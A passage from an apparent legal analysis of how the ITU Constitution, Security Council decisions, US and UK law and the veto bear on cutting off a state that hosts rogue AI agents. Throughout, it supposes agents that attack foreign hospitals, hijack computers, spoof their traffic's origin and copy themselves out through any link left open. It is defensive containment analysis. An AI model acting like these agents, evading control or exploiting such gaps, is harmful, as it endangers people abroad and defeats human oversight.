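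Clause 6 follows *Al-Dulimi* by leaving national courts room to act. A judge could order a carrier to connect a hospital that a ministry had left off the list for no good reason, without reopening the decision to isolate the country. Some governments would resist the clause because courts in different countries might rule differently, and because one mistaken order could give the agents a way out.

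Under the 14-day limit in clause 7, members must look at the evidence again and vote if they want the cut to continue. This guards against isolation lasting for years because nobody acted to end it, though it also gives the agents a date to wait for. The Council could meet a few days before the deadline to renew the measures, or shorten them if the inspectors had already finished.

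## What the ITU Constitution allows each member to stop

Each ITU member can cut its own telecommunications with the host state without consent from the ITU or the Security Council. If enough members did this together, they could probably isolate the host without breaching the ITU Constitution, though no court or ITU body appears to have considered such a case. The Constitution does not let the ITU order a disconnection, and it gives no member a right to disable links on another member's territory.

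### Stoppage and suspension

Article 34 lets a member stop particular private communications. Article 35 lets it suspend a whole service, such as all traffic with one country. The conditions below come from the ITU's text.

| | Private telegrams | Other private communications | International service |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Provision** | Article 34(1) | Article 34(2) | Article 35 |
| **What a member may stop** | Any private telegram | Any other private telecommunications | The service generally, or only certain relations or kinds of correspondence, whether outgoing, incoming or in transit |
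| **Ground** | The message may appear dangerous to state security, or contrary to national law, public order or decency | The same | None required |
| **Notice** | Immediately to the office of origin, unless this may itself appear dangerous to state security | None required | Immediately to every other member, through the ITU's Secretary-General |

In ITU usage, a "relation" is the exchange of traffic between two countries. A member can therefore suspend service with one country and keep it running with all the others.

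If agents in three of the host's data centres were attacking hospitals in Japan, Article 34 would allow Japan to have its carriers drop private traffic from those data centres. The words "may appear dangerous" set a low standard, and Japan would not have to convince other governments first, but it would need a national law that allowed the stoppage. Article 37 protects the secrecy of international correspondence but lets members pass correspondence to their authorities to apply national law, so Japan could probably examine the traffic for signs of the agents.

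If the agents were sending messages through hijacked computers all over the host state, Japan might have to cut off everything. Article 35 covers both government and private telecommunications and requires only a notice to other members. Japan could try to avoid giving notice by using Article 34 again and claiming that any message from the host may appear dangerous, but this would stretch an article about particular communications. Article 34 also covers only private telecommunications, which exclude messages from ministers, military commanders and diplomats, and the agents could break into a ministry's computers as well as a bank's.

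The notice must be immediate, but it need not come in advance. Japan could disconnect the host and notify the other members a few minutes later, so the agents would get no warning.

Egypt gave no notice when it took most of the country off the internet in 2011. CCDCOE's *Scenario 24*, a legal analysis of a hypothetical internet blockage, cites the view in *Tallinn Manual 2.0* that Egypt still had the right to suspend the service. On that view, failing to notify is a separate breach and does not make the suspension unlawful. The words "provided that" in Article 35 could support a stricter reading, under which a member that gives no notice has no right to suspend service.

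### Whether the articles cover the internet

The Constitution's definition of telecommunication includes sending or receiving "intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio or light. This covers internet data in a fibre cable or on a satellite link. The definition does not require a human sender, so it also covers messages between two copies of an agent.

Private ownership makes little difference, because the Constitution's term for a carrier, "operating agency", includes any company that runs an installation intended for an international telecommunication service.

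Article 35 might not apply to a cable that a cloud company uses only to copy data between its own data centres. The Constitution defines an international telecommunication service as "the offering of a telecommunication capability" between stations in different countries, and a company that carries only its own data may not be offering anything. Article 34 would still apply, because it covers private telecommunications of any kind.

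The host would gain little by arguing that Article 35 was never meant for internet traffic. It could base this argument on the position of some governments, including the United States, that have resisted using ITU treaties to regulate the internet. But if the Constitution did not apply to the internet, its duties to keep traffic moving would not apply either, and a member would need no exception from them.

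### The duties these rights qualify

In Article 33, members recognise the public's right to use the international service and promise the same service to all users in each category of correspondence. Article 38 requires them to take the steps needed for a "rapid and uninterrupted exchange" of international traffic. These articles are better read as subject to Article 35, which would have no purpose if every suspension breached them. Read alone, they would make it hard to justify isolating anyone.

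Articles 33 and 38 still affect how a member should carry out a suspension. Article 38 requires members to safeguard the channels within their jurisdiction and maintain their own sections of international circuits. A carrier can restore service later if it switches off its equipment and keeps it in working order, but not if it destroys a cable station. Article 33 promises equal treatment, which is a reason to define exemptions by type, such as all medical communications, rather than favour one company over its competitors.

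Under Article 36, members accept no responsibility towards users of international services, particularly for damages. A company that lost its customers in the host state therefore could not bring a claim against its government under the ITU Constitution, though it might have one under national law. As CCDCOE points out, the article does not release a government from responsibility towards other states.

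The most difficult duty is in Article 40, which requires international services to give "absolute priority" to communications about safety of life and to exceptionally urgent messages from the World Health Organization about epidemics. Article 40 may only rank messages on a service that is running, in which case it no longer applies once a member has suspended the service. Or it may require members to always keep some channel open for emergencies. Article 35 makes no exception for safety of life, which favours the first reading. But Article 46 obliges radio stations to accept distress calls regardless of their origin, and it would be hard to defend ignoring a sinking ship because it came from the host state. Article 35 allows members to suspend some kinds of correspondence and not others, so they can avoid the problem by exempting emergency traffic.

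### Each member's own end of the link

In Articles 34 and 35, members "reserve" a right, which means that they keep a freedom they had before joining the ITU and gain no new power over each other. The preamble of the Constitution (ITU, 1992) recognises "the sovereign right of each State to regulate its telecommunication", which limits the right to a state's own telecommunication. France can therefore tell carriers in Marseille to stop exchanging traffic with the host, but it cannot use Article 35 to justify disabling a router inside the host or cutting a cable at its landing point in Kenya.

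The same distinction applies to satellites. A government is withholding a service when it tells a satellite company it licenses to stop serving the host. Jamming the host's own satellite signals, however, may breach Article 45, which forbids harmful interference with other members' radio services that follow the ITU's rules.

When a member suspends service, the Secretary-General passes on the notice. Article 35 does not require the Secretary-General to approve the reasons, and it does not let the ITU start a suspension itself. The ITU's agreement with the UN becomes relevant only if the Security Council acts.

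A host that thought a suspension unlawful could seek negotiations or arbitration under Article 56. Some members have also accepted an optional protocol on compulsory settlement of disputes. But CCDCOE quotes the view that "no enforcement mechanism exists" if a state ignores the outcome. Arbitration would also probably take far longer than the emergency.

### Iran's shutdowns

Iran is the most recent government reported to have used these articles to defend cutting international links, though it cut only its own. On 8 January 2026, during protests over the economy, the authorities began a nationwide blackout. Connectivity to the global internet fell by about 98 per cent, according to *Internet shutdowns*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reports that a second nationwide blackout began on 28 February, after American and Israeli strikes. *The Internet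 as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) describes access gradually returning that June, after a blackout of 88 days.

Hogan Lovells reports that Iran used both articles to justify its communications ban, but does not quote an Iranian document that cites them. It is also unclear whether Iran notified other members. Iran's High Council for Human Rights defended the January restrictions in *An Elucidating Report on* (2026), which does not mention the ITU and relies on sovereign authority and the emergency clause of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The CircleID opinion post *The Architecture of Silence and the End of the Global Internet Commons* says that Iran told the ITU in a letter that the blackout was a "proportionate measure". If so, Iran offered a justification that Article 35 does not require.

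The High Council also denied that there had been a complete shutdown, because Iran's domestic network kept running. This does little to answer the human rights argument, but it fits Article 35, which deals with international service. A government that also switched off local networks would need a different legal basis.

Iran's experience shows why human rights lawyers distrust these articles. In 2021 Clément Voule, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, called on the ITU to make clear that governments should never use them to authorise internet shutdowns. Hogan Lovells writes that clear guidance is still missing. If the ITU issues any, it should distinguish governments that cut off their own people from foreign governments that suspend service to contain a danger. A ban on both could remove the easiest legal basis for isolating rogue agents.

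### Starlink in Iran

Iran has also asked the ITU to make others stop service from Starlink, the satellite internet network of the US company SpaceX, which has no licence in Iran. People there use smuggled terminals to get around the blackouts. *Russia, Iran accuse Elon Musk's Starlink of violating international law* (Tirone, 2026) reports an estimate of 50,000 such terminals. Iran's complaint is largely about Norway, because Norway handles the network's main registrations at the ITU.

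The Radio Regulations Board, 12 people elected by the ITU's members, has been considering the complaint since March 2023. The ITU's radio rules forbid anyone to operate a transmitter without a licence from the government responsible for it. They also require the country that registered a satellite system to limit its use, as far as practicable, to terminals that the local government has authorised.

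Norway and the United States argued that Starlink's contracts already barred use in Iran and that the company could not feasibly check every terminal. The Board rejected both arguments in decisions collected in ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services*. Terminals in Iran displayed a warning in English and Persian, which suggested that the system could detect their location. The Board also noted that Starlink had switched off more than 2,500 illegal terminals in another area. It concluded that Norway's duty to act did not depend on Iran finding the terminals first.

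At its first meeting of 2026, the Board found that Norway was not complying with its obligations, but said it had no authority to suspend the system's frequency assignments, its registered rights to use particular radio frequencies. The United States maintained that the Board was exceeding its mandate. Tehran Times' *Iran protests Norway's inaction over unauthorized Starlink operations* reports that Iran summoned the Norwegian ambassador in October because the terminals were still working.

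After three years of findings largely in Iran's favour, the ITU still could not get the terminals switched off. It would be even less able to disconnect a whole country. The dispute also shows that a willing operator could cut off service, because Starlink can locate terminals and disable them remotely. In case A, where the host government asks for help, the host could withdraw Starlink's licence and rely on the same rules as Iran. In case B, the host government might license the service and encourage people to use it, and the states trying to isolate the country could not then use those rules. They would depend on the governments that regulate the operator.

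### If many members suspended service together

Article 35 does not limit how many members may suspend service with the same country, or prohibit them from agreeing to do so at the same time. If every other member suspended its outgoing, incoming and transit traffic with that country, each would be exercising a right it could exercise alone. Together they would isolate the country, at least where private networks and satellite operators also complied.

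Members could plan this under Article 42, which allows special arrangements on telecommunication matters that do not concern the membership in general. Such arrangements must not cause technical harm to other members' services. Members would not need a special arrangement, however, because each could send the Secretary-General its own notice. They could do so even if the host argued that its isolation concerns everyone and that Article 42 therefore does not apply.

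The host's best argument is probably about good faith. Members joined the ITU to keep international traffic moving, which is hard to reconcile with all of them shutting out one member. But Article 35 requires no particular reason for a suspension, and stopping agents from attacking hospitals abroad is a much better reason than many governments have had. As with a Council order, the host's argument would become stronger if the cut continued after the agents were gone.

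The host could also cite the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty that sets more detailed rules for international services. A conference in Dubai revised them in 2012 and added a line to the preamble recognising the "right of access" of member states to international telecommunication services. Supporters wanted to protect countries from losing access for political reasons. Eighty-nine members signed the revised treaty at the conference, but the United States, Britain and many others refused, partly because they feared it would encourage government control of the internet.

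This right is a weak defence against isolation. Under Article 54 of the Constitution, a revision binds only members that have consented to it, although a member that signed and then made no decision for 36 months counts as having consented. The Regulations are subject to the Constitution, so their preamble cannot override Article 35. A right of access to services also does not clearly oblige any particular country to provide them. The right could still support the argument about good faith, especially against members that accepted the revision.

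A more serious weakness is that joint suspension is voluntary, so a neighbour could keep its links open and pass on the host's traffic. The other members could refuse that traffic too, because Article 35 covers transit. But an agent that had hijacked a computer in the neighbouring country could send messages that appeared to come from there instead of from the host. The ITU Constitution would allow the others to suspend service with the neighbour on the same terms, but this would cut off a second population because its government had declined to join the suspension.

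A veto in the Security Council does not affect rights under Article 35. In case C, where a permanent member protects the host, that member could keep its own links open but could not legally forbid other states from closing theirs. In case D, members could suspend service with a permanent member, although many would lose services they depend on. Case A might need the least coordination, because a host government that still controlled the equipment at its borders could suspend all its own international service under Article 35, and other members could close the remaining links. In every case, a government would have to consider its other treaties and the general law on acting without the Council.

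### A neighbour that depends on the host

Isolation could also cut off a country that has no agents and no part in the dispute. In a CCDCOE scenario, a state halts all its international internet traffic during protests. Its neighbour has only one internet provider, which gets most of its outside connectivity through the first state. Much of the neighbour's population loses the internet, and its hospitals, banks and police can barely operate.

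Under ITU law alone, the first state's only clear breach is its failure to give notice. Article 35 lets a member suspend transit traffic and does not mention countries that depend on that traffic. CCDCOE also considers Article 38(5), in which members recognise the need to keep electrical equipment from disrupting telecommunications in other countries, but concludes that it creates no binding duty. The wording of Article 38(5) fits electrical interference better than a refusal to carry traffic.

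The neighbour has stronger arguments outside ITU law. CCDCOE argues that the first state violated the neighbour's sovereignty by disrupting government functions such as medical services and policing, even if it did not intend to. Britain does not accept that violating sovereignty is a separate legal wrong. The neighbour might also claim for harm that crossed its border, but lawyers disagree about whether economic and social harm is enough.

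CCDCOE's example fits case A most closely if the host closes its own borders to contain the agents. If foreign governments cut the host off, the neighbour's claim against them is probably weaker, because they only withhold service on their own territory, but it is not negligible, because they would know about the neighbour's dependence before they acted. Article 35 lets them stop traffic with the host without stopping transit traffic, if carriers can separate the two. If carriers cannot, the suspending states should arrange satellite capacity for the neighbour before the cut.

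### What the 2026 conference changed

The ITU's members can amend the Constitution at their Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years. The latest ended in Doha on 27 November 2026, and 179 members took part. Neither IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) nor TelecomTalk's *ITU Members Confirm India as Host of the 2030 Plenipotentiary Conference* reports any change to Articles 33 to 40. The members agreed to promote secure uses of AI, to make cables, land networks and satellites more resilient, and to identify urgent connectivity needs for humanitarian assistance in emergencies. Identifying those needs could help a government decide what to exempt from a suspension.

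The conference was unlikely to amend these articles in response to rogue agents because of its timetable. Under Article 55, proposed amendments must reach the Secretary-General at least eight months before the conference opens. The deadline for Doha was in early March, about four months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Members could still suggest changes to proposals already submitted, but adoption requires two-thirds of the accredited delegations with voting rights, and an amendment binds only the members that ratify it. The next conference is in India in 2030.

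## How a Council decision would bind states, carriers and internet bodies

A binding order from the Security Council would oblige every UN member to cut its links with the host state. But nothing would change at a cable landing station until a government used its own law to make the station's operator comply. The bodies that manage internet names and addresses raise different problems, and isolation would probably work better without involving them. A neighbouring state that does not comply would probably be the greatest weakness.

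### From the Council to its members

Under Article 25 of the Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". This phrase may mean that members must obey only decisions that comply with the Charter, in which case a government that thought an isolation order unlawful could refuse it. Or it may describe how members must carry out the decisions. The first reading has some support in the International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion on Namibia, where the Court referred to a duty to comply with decisions adopted in accordance with the Charter. But if every government could decide for itself whether an order was lawful, the duty would be hardly stronger than the one in the League of Nations Covenant. The sensible compromise is to presume that a decision is valid, so that a state that refuses takes the risk of being wrong.

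Article 25 also binds the host. In case B, where the host refuses to act and has no protector, it would break the Charter by keeping its end of a cable open after the vote, even if it had broken no law before then.

Under Article 48, the Council may require action from all members or only some. Full isolation needs all members, but the Council could give specific tasks to the few states where the target state's cables land, whose land lines cross its border, or which license the satellite operators that serve it. Article 48 also requires members to carry out decisions through the international agencies they belong to. Resolution 277 on Southern Rhodesia, for example, called on members to suspend any membership the regime had in UN agencies. The United Nations' *Article 48*, part of the UN's survey of its own practice, records no decision explicitly under this article in the period it covers,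 though some fell implicitly within it.

Taiwan is a gap in this system because it belongs to neither the UN nor the ITU, yet more than a dozen international cables land there. It has voluntarily followed some UN sanctions, including those on North Korea, and the Council would have to rely on it to do so again.

### When the order conflicts with another treaty

Under Article 103, members' obligations under the Charter prevail over those under any other international agreement. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in April 1992, in the dispute over the Lockerbie bombing. Libya refused to hand over the two suspects, relying on the 1971 Montreal Convention on attacks against civil aircraft, which lets a state holding a suspect submit the case to its own prosecutors instead of extraditing him. Libya sued Britain and the United States and asked the Court to stop them from coercing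 it while the case continued. Three days after the hearings ended, the Council adopted resolution 748, which made the demand for the suspects binding and imposed a flight ban on Libya.

The Court refused Libya's request by eleven votes to five. It held that the duty to carry out Council decisions appeared to cover resolution 748 and prevailed over the Montreal Convention. It would not give interim protection to any rights Libya had held before the resolution.

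The 1992 orders were preliminary, and the Court said it was not yet definitively deciding the resolution's legal effect. In 1998 it allowed the case to proceed because Libya had filed it before the Council acted. The parties dropped the case in 2003, so the Court never ruled on whether a Council decision could permanently extinguish a state's treaty rights. The orders still strongly support a government that cuts its links on the Council's instructions, since a host that sued would probably be unable to get the links restored while it waited for judgment.

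A Council decision to cut off a state's communications is unlikely to conflict with the ITU Constitution, which already lets members suspend service. Article 103 of the Charter, which gives Charter obligations priority over other treaties, would matter more if a trade agreement promised the targeted state's companies access to a member's telephone network. The World Trade Organization's agreement on services has an exception for action under the Charter to maintain peace, but other treaties may not.

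Article 103 gives priority to obligations under the Charter, so a Council recommendation to isolate the host would not clearly override a state's other treaty obligations. In 2007 Britain's highest court applied the article to a power that the Council had authorised but not required states to use, in a case about a man whom British forces had detained in Iraq. Other courts might not extend the article that far.

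### What the ITU would have to do

In the draft of its 1947 agreement with the UN, which was put before the General Assembly, the ITU promised "all possible assistance" to the UN's principal organs, including the Security Council (United Nations, 1947). This assistance had to be in accordance with both the Charter and the ITU's own convention. The ITU's treaties give it no power to disconnect a country, so the agreement cannot require it to do so.

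A separate article dealt with formal UN recommendations, mainly on economic and social matters. The ITU agreed only to pass them to the appropriate organ "for such action as may seem proper", and to report on the result. The UN's Economic and Social Council, which negotiated the text, accepted it reluctantly, attributing its differences from other agencies' agreements to special circumstances and saying that it should not be a precedent. The Economic and Social Council also made its approval conditional on the ITU complying with a General Assembly resolution directed against Franco's Spain. UN members were therefore prepared from the start to use their position in the ITU against a particular government, as Article 48 requires when a Security Council decision calls for it.

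The ITU could still help by quickly circulating members' suspension notices, sharing its records of satellite systems, and lending satellite terminals for hospitals, as it does after natural disasters. According to a later United Nations commentary, if helping the Security Council costs an agency a substantial amount, the agency and the UN must consult on a fair way to pay for it.

### Getting the order into American law

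If one of the host's cables comes ashore in Virginia, the president's clearest authority to cut it is Section 5 of the United Nations Participation Act of 1945, codified as *Economic and communication sanctions pursuant to United Nations Security Council Resolution*. When the Council calls on the United States to apply measures it has decided under Article 41, the president may "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" communications between a foreign country and the United States. The section repeats Article 41's list, from rail to "other means of communication", and applies despite any other law. A person who wilfully violates an order issued under the section faces a fine of up to $1 million, and an individual can also be imprisoned for up to 20 years.

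The president has this power only if the Council has made a decision under Article 41. A recommendation would not be enough. The resolution's sponsors should name the article, because a carrier's lawyers could dispute whether a general reference to the Council's enforcement powers was sufficient.

Without a Council decision, a U.S. president would probably turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the usual basis for American sanctions. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* requires the president first to declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. Agents attacking from foreign data centres would probably qualify, even if an American company had built the agents.

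But the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, which sets out these powers, also limits them sharply. The president may not regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", any postal, telegraphic, telephonic or other personal communication that transfers nothing of value. He also may not stop the import or export of information in any format or medium. A message between two copies of an agent is hardly a personal communication, but it travels over the same fibre as family video calls, and cutting the fibre would stop both. In 2020 a federal judge blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok because they probably went beyond these limits, and an order to disconnect a whole country would be much harder to defend.

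Another route is the Communications Act, which lets the president close cable and telephone facilities after proclaiming a war or threat of war involving the United States. Making such a proclamation about a country whose government might be asking for help would be alarming.

Section 5 has none of IEEPA's exemptions, but it also lacks IEEPA's protection from lawsuits for companies that follow an order in good faith. TURBOFAC's *United Nations Participation Act of 1945*, a commentary for sanctions lawyers, notes that the president's order cites both laws when American sanctions relate to a Council resolution. Citing both would also be wise in an order to cut off a state's communications, though a court might still have to decide whether IEEPA's protection covered a cut that only Section 5 allowed.

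Congress can also stop the United States from complying. In 1971 it passed a law that allowed chrome imports from Southern Rhodesia despite the UN sanctions. The next year, a federal appeals court accepted that Congress could do this, even though it put the country in breach of the Charter. Chrome imports became illegal again only in March 1977, when Congress amended Section 5.

Past orders were also slow. President Lyndon Johnson took almost three weeks to carry out the Council's first mandatory sanctions on Southern Rhodesia and two months to carry out the wider ones of 1968. President Bill Clinton issued his order on the Rwandan arms embargo nine days after the May 1994 resolution. Section 5 does not require such delays, but officials could meet a deadline of a few hours only if they had already drafted the order.

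### How Britain differs

Britain's United Nations Act 1946 also lets the government carry out Article 41 measures without a new act of Parliament. It does not mention communications, but it allows any provision that appears "necessary or expedient" to apply the measures effectively. This wording has proved weaker in court than the American list, although it sounds broader.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UK government made orders under the act to freeze the assets of suspected terrorists. In January 2010 the UK Supreme Court struck down one order and part of another in *Ahmed v HM Treasury*. It held that ministers could override basic rights, such as access to a court, only if Parliament had clearly said so, and that the act's general wording did not do this. About two weeks later, Parliament passed emergency legislation to keep some of the freezes in force.

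A British order to cut all communications with the host might meet the same objection, because it would restrict free expression and family life for many people in Britain. The government now carries out most UN sanctions under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018. That act gives ministers a firmer basis because it allows other measures needed to comply with a UN obligation. But it does not expressly mention cutting off a country either, whereas the American statute includes the word "communication".

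### From the government to the landing station

The Council does not normally give orders to companies. In *The Security Council and Non-State Domestic Actors*, Borlini examined 758 resolutions that the Council adopted under its enforcement powers between 1990 and 2019, and found that it dealt with individuals, companies and armed groups more often than earlier studies had suggested. But he accepts that international law still usually binds private actors indirectly, by requiring states to pass rules for them. This makes practical sense for carriers, because they need to know which circuits to cut, whom to call with questions and what happens if they make a mistake, and a Council resolution will not include these details.

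A national order would probably go to the company that holds the landing licence. Consortiums with members in many countries own some cables, but one company usually runs each landing station. Its engineers could switch off the circuits to the host and leave other routes running. Internet providers and satellite operators would need orders at the same time, or traffic might move to another link.

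American orders can also reach American carriers outside the United States. Clinton's order on Rwanda covered the foreign branches of American companies. It applied regardless of "any contract entered into" before it took effect, unless regulations made an exception. That wording matters for cables because Article 103 overrides treaties between states but does not mention contracts between companies. Without a similar clause, a carrier that cut the link might owe damages to its customers in the host state.

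Companies may also cut off more than the law requires. Pakistan's largest fixed-line operator built cables to connect with Iran, but they were never used because the equipment supplier refused to let its products carry traffic for Iran, according to Badiei's *Sanctions and the Internet*. The report was funded by RIPE NCC, which registers internet addresses for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. In 1999 an American satellite company was unsure whether new US sanctions allowed it to keep providing an internet feed to Yugoslavia.

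A carrier facing a million-dollar fine would have a strong reason to disconnect a hospital that the Council meant to exempt. To prevent this, governments would need to send carriers a list of permitted circuits with the order and promise not to prosecute them for keeping those circuits open.

### Names and addresses

Two private organisations manage much of the naming and addressing that people use to find a country's networks. ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates the top level of the website naming system, including country endings such as .fr. RIPE NCC, an association in Amsterdam, is one of five regional bodies that register numeric internet addresses. Neither is a party to the Charter or answers to the ITU.

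After Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's country-code domains, help cancel the security certificates of Russian websites and shut down the root servers in Russia. It also asked RIPE NCC to withdraw Russian members' right to use their IP addresses. ICANN refused, saying that its job was to keep the internet working and that it had no power to impose sanctions. RIPE NCC also refused, saying that conflicts between states should not affect people's means of communication.

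Their refusals do not show what they would do under a binding Council order. Ukraine made its request without a Council decision, and no law compelled either body to agree. If the United States or the Netherlands turned a Council decision into national law, ICANN or RIPE NCC would have to obey it or challenge it in court. RIPE NCC already applies sanctions against particular members. Badiei reports that in 2020 the Dutch foreign ministry confirmed that internet addresses are economic resources under EU sanctions law, so RIPE NCC must freeze those it has provided to anyone on the EU sanctions list. In practice, the holder can keep using frozen addresses but cannot transfer them or get new ones.

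The better reason to leave these bodies out of an isolation order is that their tools would not cut off the agents and would disrupt services inside the host. Agents do not need the host's country-code domain, because they can use numeric addresses or names registered elsewhere. Deleting an address from RIPE NCC's records would not disconnect it either, since other networks could keep carrying its traffic. Removing the country-code domain would gradually break websites and email inside the host, including services that local hospitals and schools use to communicate with each other. It might also persuade other governments to set up their own naming systems, which would outlast the emergency.

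### A member that refuses

African states' refusal in 1998 to comply with sanctions on Libya is the clearest example of states openly rejecting Council sanctions together. The Organization of African Unity argued that the sanctions resolutions broke several Charter rules, including the one requiring a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, since Britain and the United States had voted on their own quarrel with Libya. The argument was weak because that rule applies to decisions about peaceful settlement, and the Council had imposed the sanctions under its enforcement powers. Several African presidents flew to Tripoli that year without the sanctions committee's permission, and the Council does not appear to have punished any of their countries.

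The sanctions on Libya still cost the country a great deal and helped to bring about a trial, even though a few flights broke them. Cutting off a state's communications would be far easier to undermine, because an agent could copy a one-terabyte model in 80 seconds over a single fibre connection carrying 100 gigabits a second. If one neighbour kept such a line open for an afternoon, it could make every other government's compliance pointless.

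A neighbour that kept a line to the host open would be breaking Article 25, and also Article 2(5), which forbids members to assist a state against which the UN is taking enforcement action. The illegality would not cut the line, but other states could look for the host's traffic coming through the neighbour and block it. An unconcealed connection would often show up in the routes that networks announce to each other. A hidden one would be much harder to find, and the neighbour's government might not even know about it if a smuggler or a small local provider ran the link.

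The neighbour may also have good reasons to refuse. It may depend on the host for electricity, trade or its own internet connection, and the Charter guarantees it no compensation. The resolution's sponsors would do better to offer the host's neighbours satellite capacity and money before the vote than to threaten them with sanctions after the agents have crossed the border.

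## How a veto would block the decision

Any permanent member can stop the Security Council from ordering isolation, even if the other fourteen members vote for it and even if the agents are running in that member's own data centres. Existing proposals to restrain the veto would not change this in an emergency. The permanent members could authorise isolation in advance, as they did with sanctions on Iran in 2015, but they would have to agree without knowing which country they would be isolating.

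### Nine votes and no permanent member against

Under Article 27 of the Charter, procedural decisions need nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and no member can veto them. A permanent member therefore cannot keep the agents off the Council's agenda. Article 27(3) requires nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members" for all other decisions, such as a finding of a threat to the peace and any order that follows from it.

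Read literally, the Charter's voting rule would require all five permanent members to vote in favour. Since its early years, however, the Council has not counted an abstention as a veto, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in its 1971 opinion on Namibia. Resolution 748, which imposed the flight ban on Libya, passed with ten votes while China and four others abstained. In October 2025 Russia allowed an American text on Western Sahara, a disputed territory that Morocco largely controls, to pass, although its ambassador called the first draft unbalanced. He said Russia had chosen not to block the decision, according to EFE's *Rusia no vetó resolución sobre Sáhara*. Sponsors of an isolation order would therefore need only abstentions from reluctant permanent members.

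An isolation order would still need nine votes, so seven members could defeat a draft by withholding theirs. On 30 October 2026 a Russian draft to extend the UN mission in Western Sahara got three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions. AP's *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* reports that the United States opposed the draft but did not need its veto. The Straits Times' *Russia, US veto rival UN Western Sahara resolutions* describes the same American vote as a veto and has eleven members voting against. On either account, the draft fell far short of nine votes. Governments that rely on the host for trade or internet transit could defeat an isolation order in the same way, without any permanent member's help.

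### Why a host with a veto may vote

Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from decisions under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, and Article 52(3), on settlement through regional bodies. The Council's enforcement powers are in Chapter VII, so a permanent member that hosts the agents may vote on whether they are a threat to the peace, whether to demand that it shut down its data centres, and whether other states must cut it off.

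The powers that drafted the Charter intended a permanent member to be able to block such a decision. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) quotes their joint statement at San Francisco that permanent members could not be expected to take on serious obligations because of a decision "in which they had not concurred".

The duty to abstain might still matter for fact-finding. The Council's power to investigate a situation is in Chapter VI, so a permanent member that was a party to a dispute about the agents should abstain from a vote on sending engineers to its data centres. But it could argue that the matter was a "situation", not a "dispute", and members have largely ignored the rule for decades. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, and a scholar's count of 16 failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. In February 2022 Russia vetoed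 a draft deploring its invasion of Ukraine. Norway objected that Russia, as a party to a dispute, should have abstained "in the spirit of the Charter".

In March 2026 Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft General Assembly resolution to revive the rule and define "party to a dispute", according to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). A clearer definition could make it easier to order an investigation. The host could still vote on isolation, and investigators would still need its permission to enter.

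### The four cases under the rule

In case A, where the host asks for help, a permanent member has little reason to veto on the host's behalf. A doubtful member might also abstain out of respect for the host's wishes. China and Russia abstained in 2007 when the Council, with ten votes in favour, set up the Lebanese court at the prime minister's request.

Case B assumes that no permanent member will protect the host, so the sponsors mainly need to find nine votes. But in both Case A and Case B, a permanent member could still veto isolation for reasons unrelated to the host.

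In case C, a permanent member of the Security Council protects the host state and can veto the decision however large the majority. Within three days in November 2024, Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the war in Sudan and the United States vetoed one on Gaza, although the other fourteen members voted for each.

In case D, where the host itself has a veto, the other members could still put the draft to a vote to make the host oppose it publicly, but they could not adopt the order over its veto.

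### Objections that have nothing to do with protecting the host

A permanent member might veto isolation because the cut would hurt its own people and companies. For example, the host in case A might carry a large share of France's traffic with Asia, or American companies might keep customer records there. To avoid a veto, sponsors could offer to exempt transit traffic, delay the cut for a few hours while companies copied essential records, or help foreign citizens leave. But copying the records might also copy the agents, which could defeat the purpose of the cut.

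Permanent members have used the veto to protect economic interests. Between 1974 and 1981, France, Britain and the United States jointly vetoed ten draft resolutions on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia. All three had strong economic ties with South Africa. Security Council Report notes that they often argued that punishing the South African government would be counterproductive. A permanent member could make a similar argument against cutting off a state's communications.

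China's veto in February 1999 had even less to do with the country it affected. It ended a UN peacekeeping mission in Macedonia weeks after Macedonia established diplomatic relations with Taiwan. China said the mission had done its job, but most other governments thought Taiwan was the reason. A host state could similarly lose the help it had asked for because of an unrelated dispute.

Fear of setting a precedent is harder to overcome by bargaining. A permanent member might agree that these agents are dangerous and still not want the Council to be able to disconnect a country, because it or an ally could be the next target. It might also oppose cutting off information on principle, as the United States did over Southern Rhodesia in 1970. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have treated climate change as a security matter across the Council's work, arguing that this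 would politicise a scientific and economic question. Russia has expressed similar doubts about the Council's role in AI.

The Council sometimes responds to this fear by stating that a resolution applies only to the case at hand. When it let foreign navies pursue pirates into Somali waters in 2008, it wrote that the authorisation applied only to Somalia and did not create customary international law. An isolation order could include a similar clause. The clause would reassure lawyers more than politicians, because a government that later wanted to isolate another country could still point out that the Council had done it before.

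### Drafts that never reach a vote

A permanent member can often get sponsors to weaken a draft or not put it to a vote just by threatening a veto. Diplomats call this a "pocket veto". Security Council Report lists Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the places where such threats, explicit or implied, prevented meaningful action against atrocities. Nobody can count these threats reliably, because many drafts leave no public record and diplomats may disagree about whether anyone made a threat.

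Negotiations over isolation might begin with a draft in which the Council "decides" that all states "shall" cut their links. The host's ally would say it could accept only "calls upon". The sponsors might agree to have something to show for their work, but the change would probably turn an order into a request. The ally might then ask them to remove the host's name.

A weaker draft may also be vetoed. In April 2026 Russia and China vetoed a draft on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz despite eleven votes in favour. The draft sought to "strongly encourage" states that use the route to act, according to UN News' *Security Council* (2026).

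Bargaining also takes time. If the ally asks for two days to consult its capital, it gives the agents two days without voting against anything. The sponsors could set a deadline and force a vote, but they would have to give up on a compromise.

### The record to late 2026

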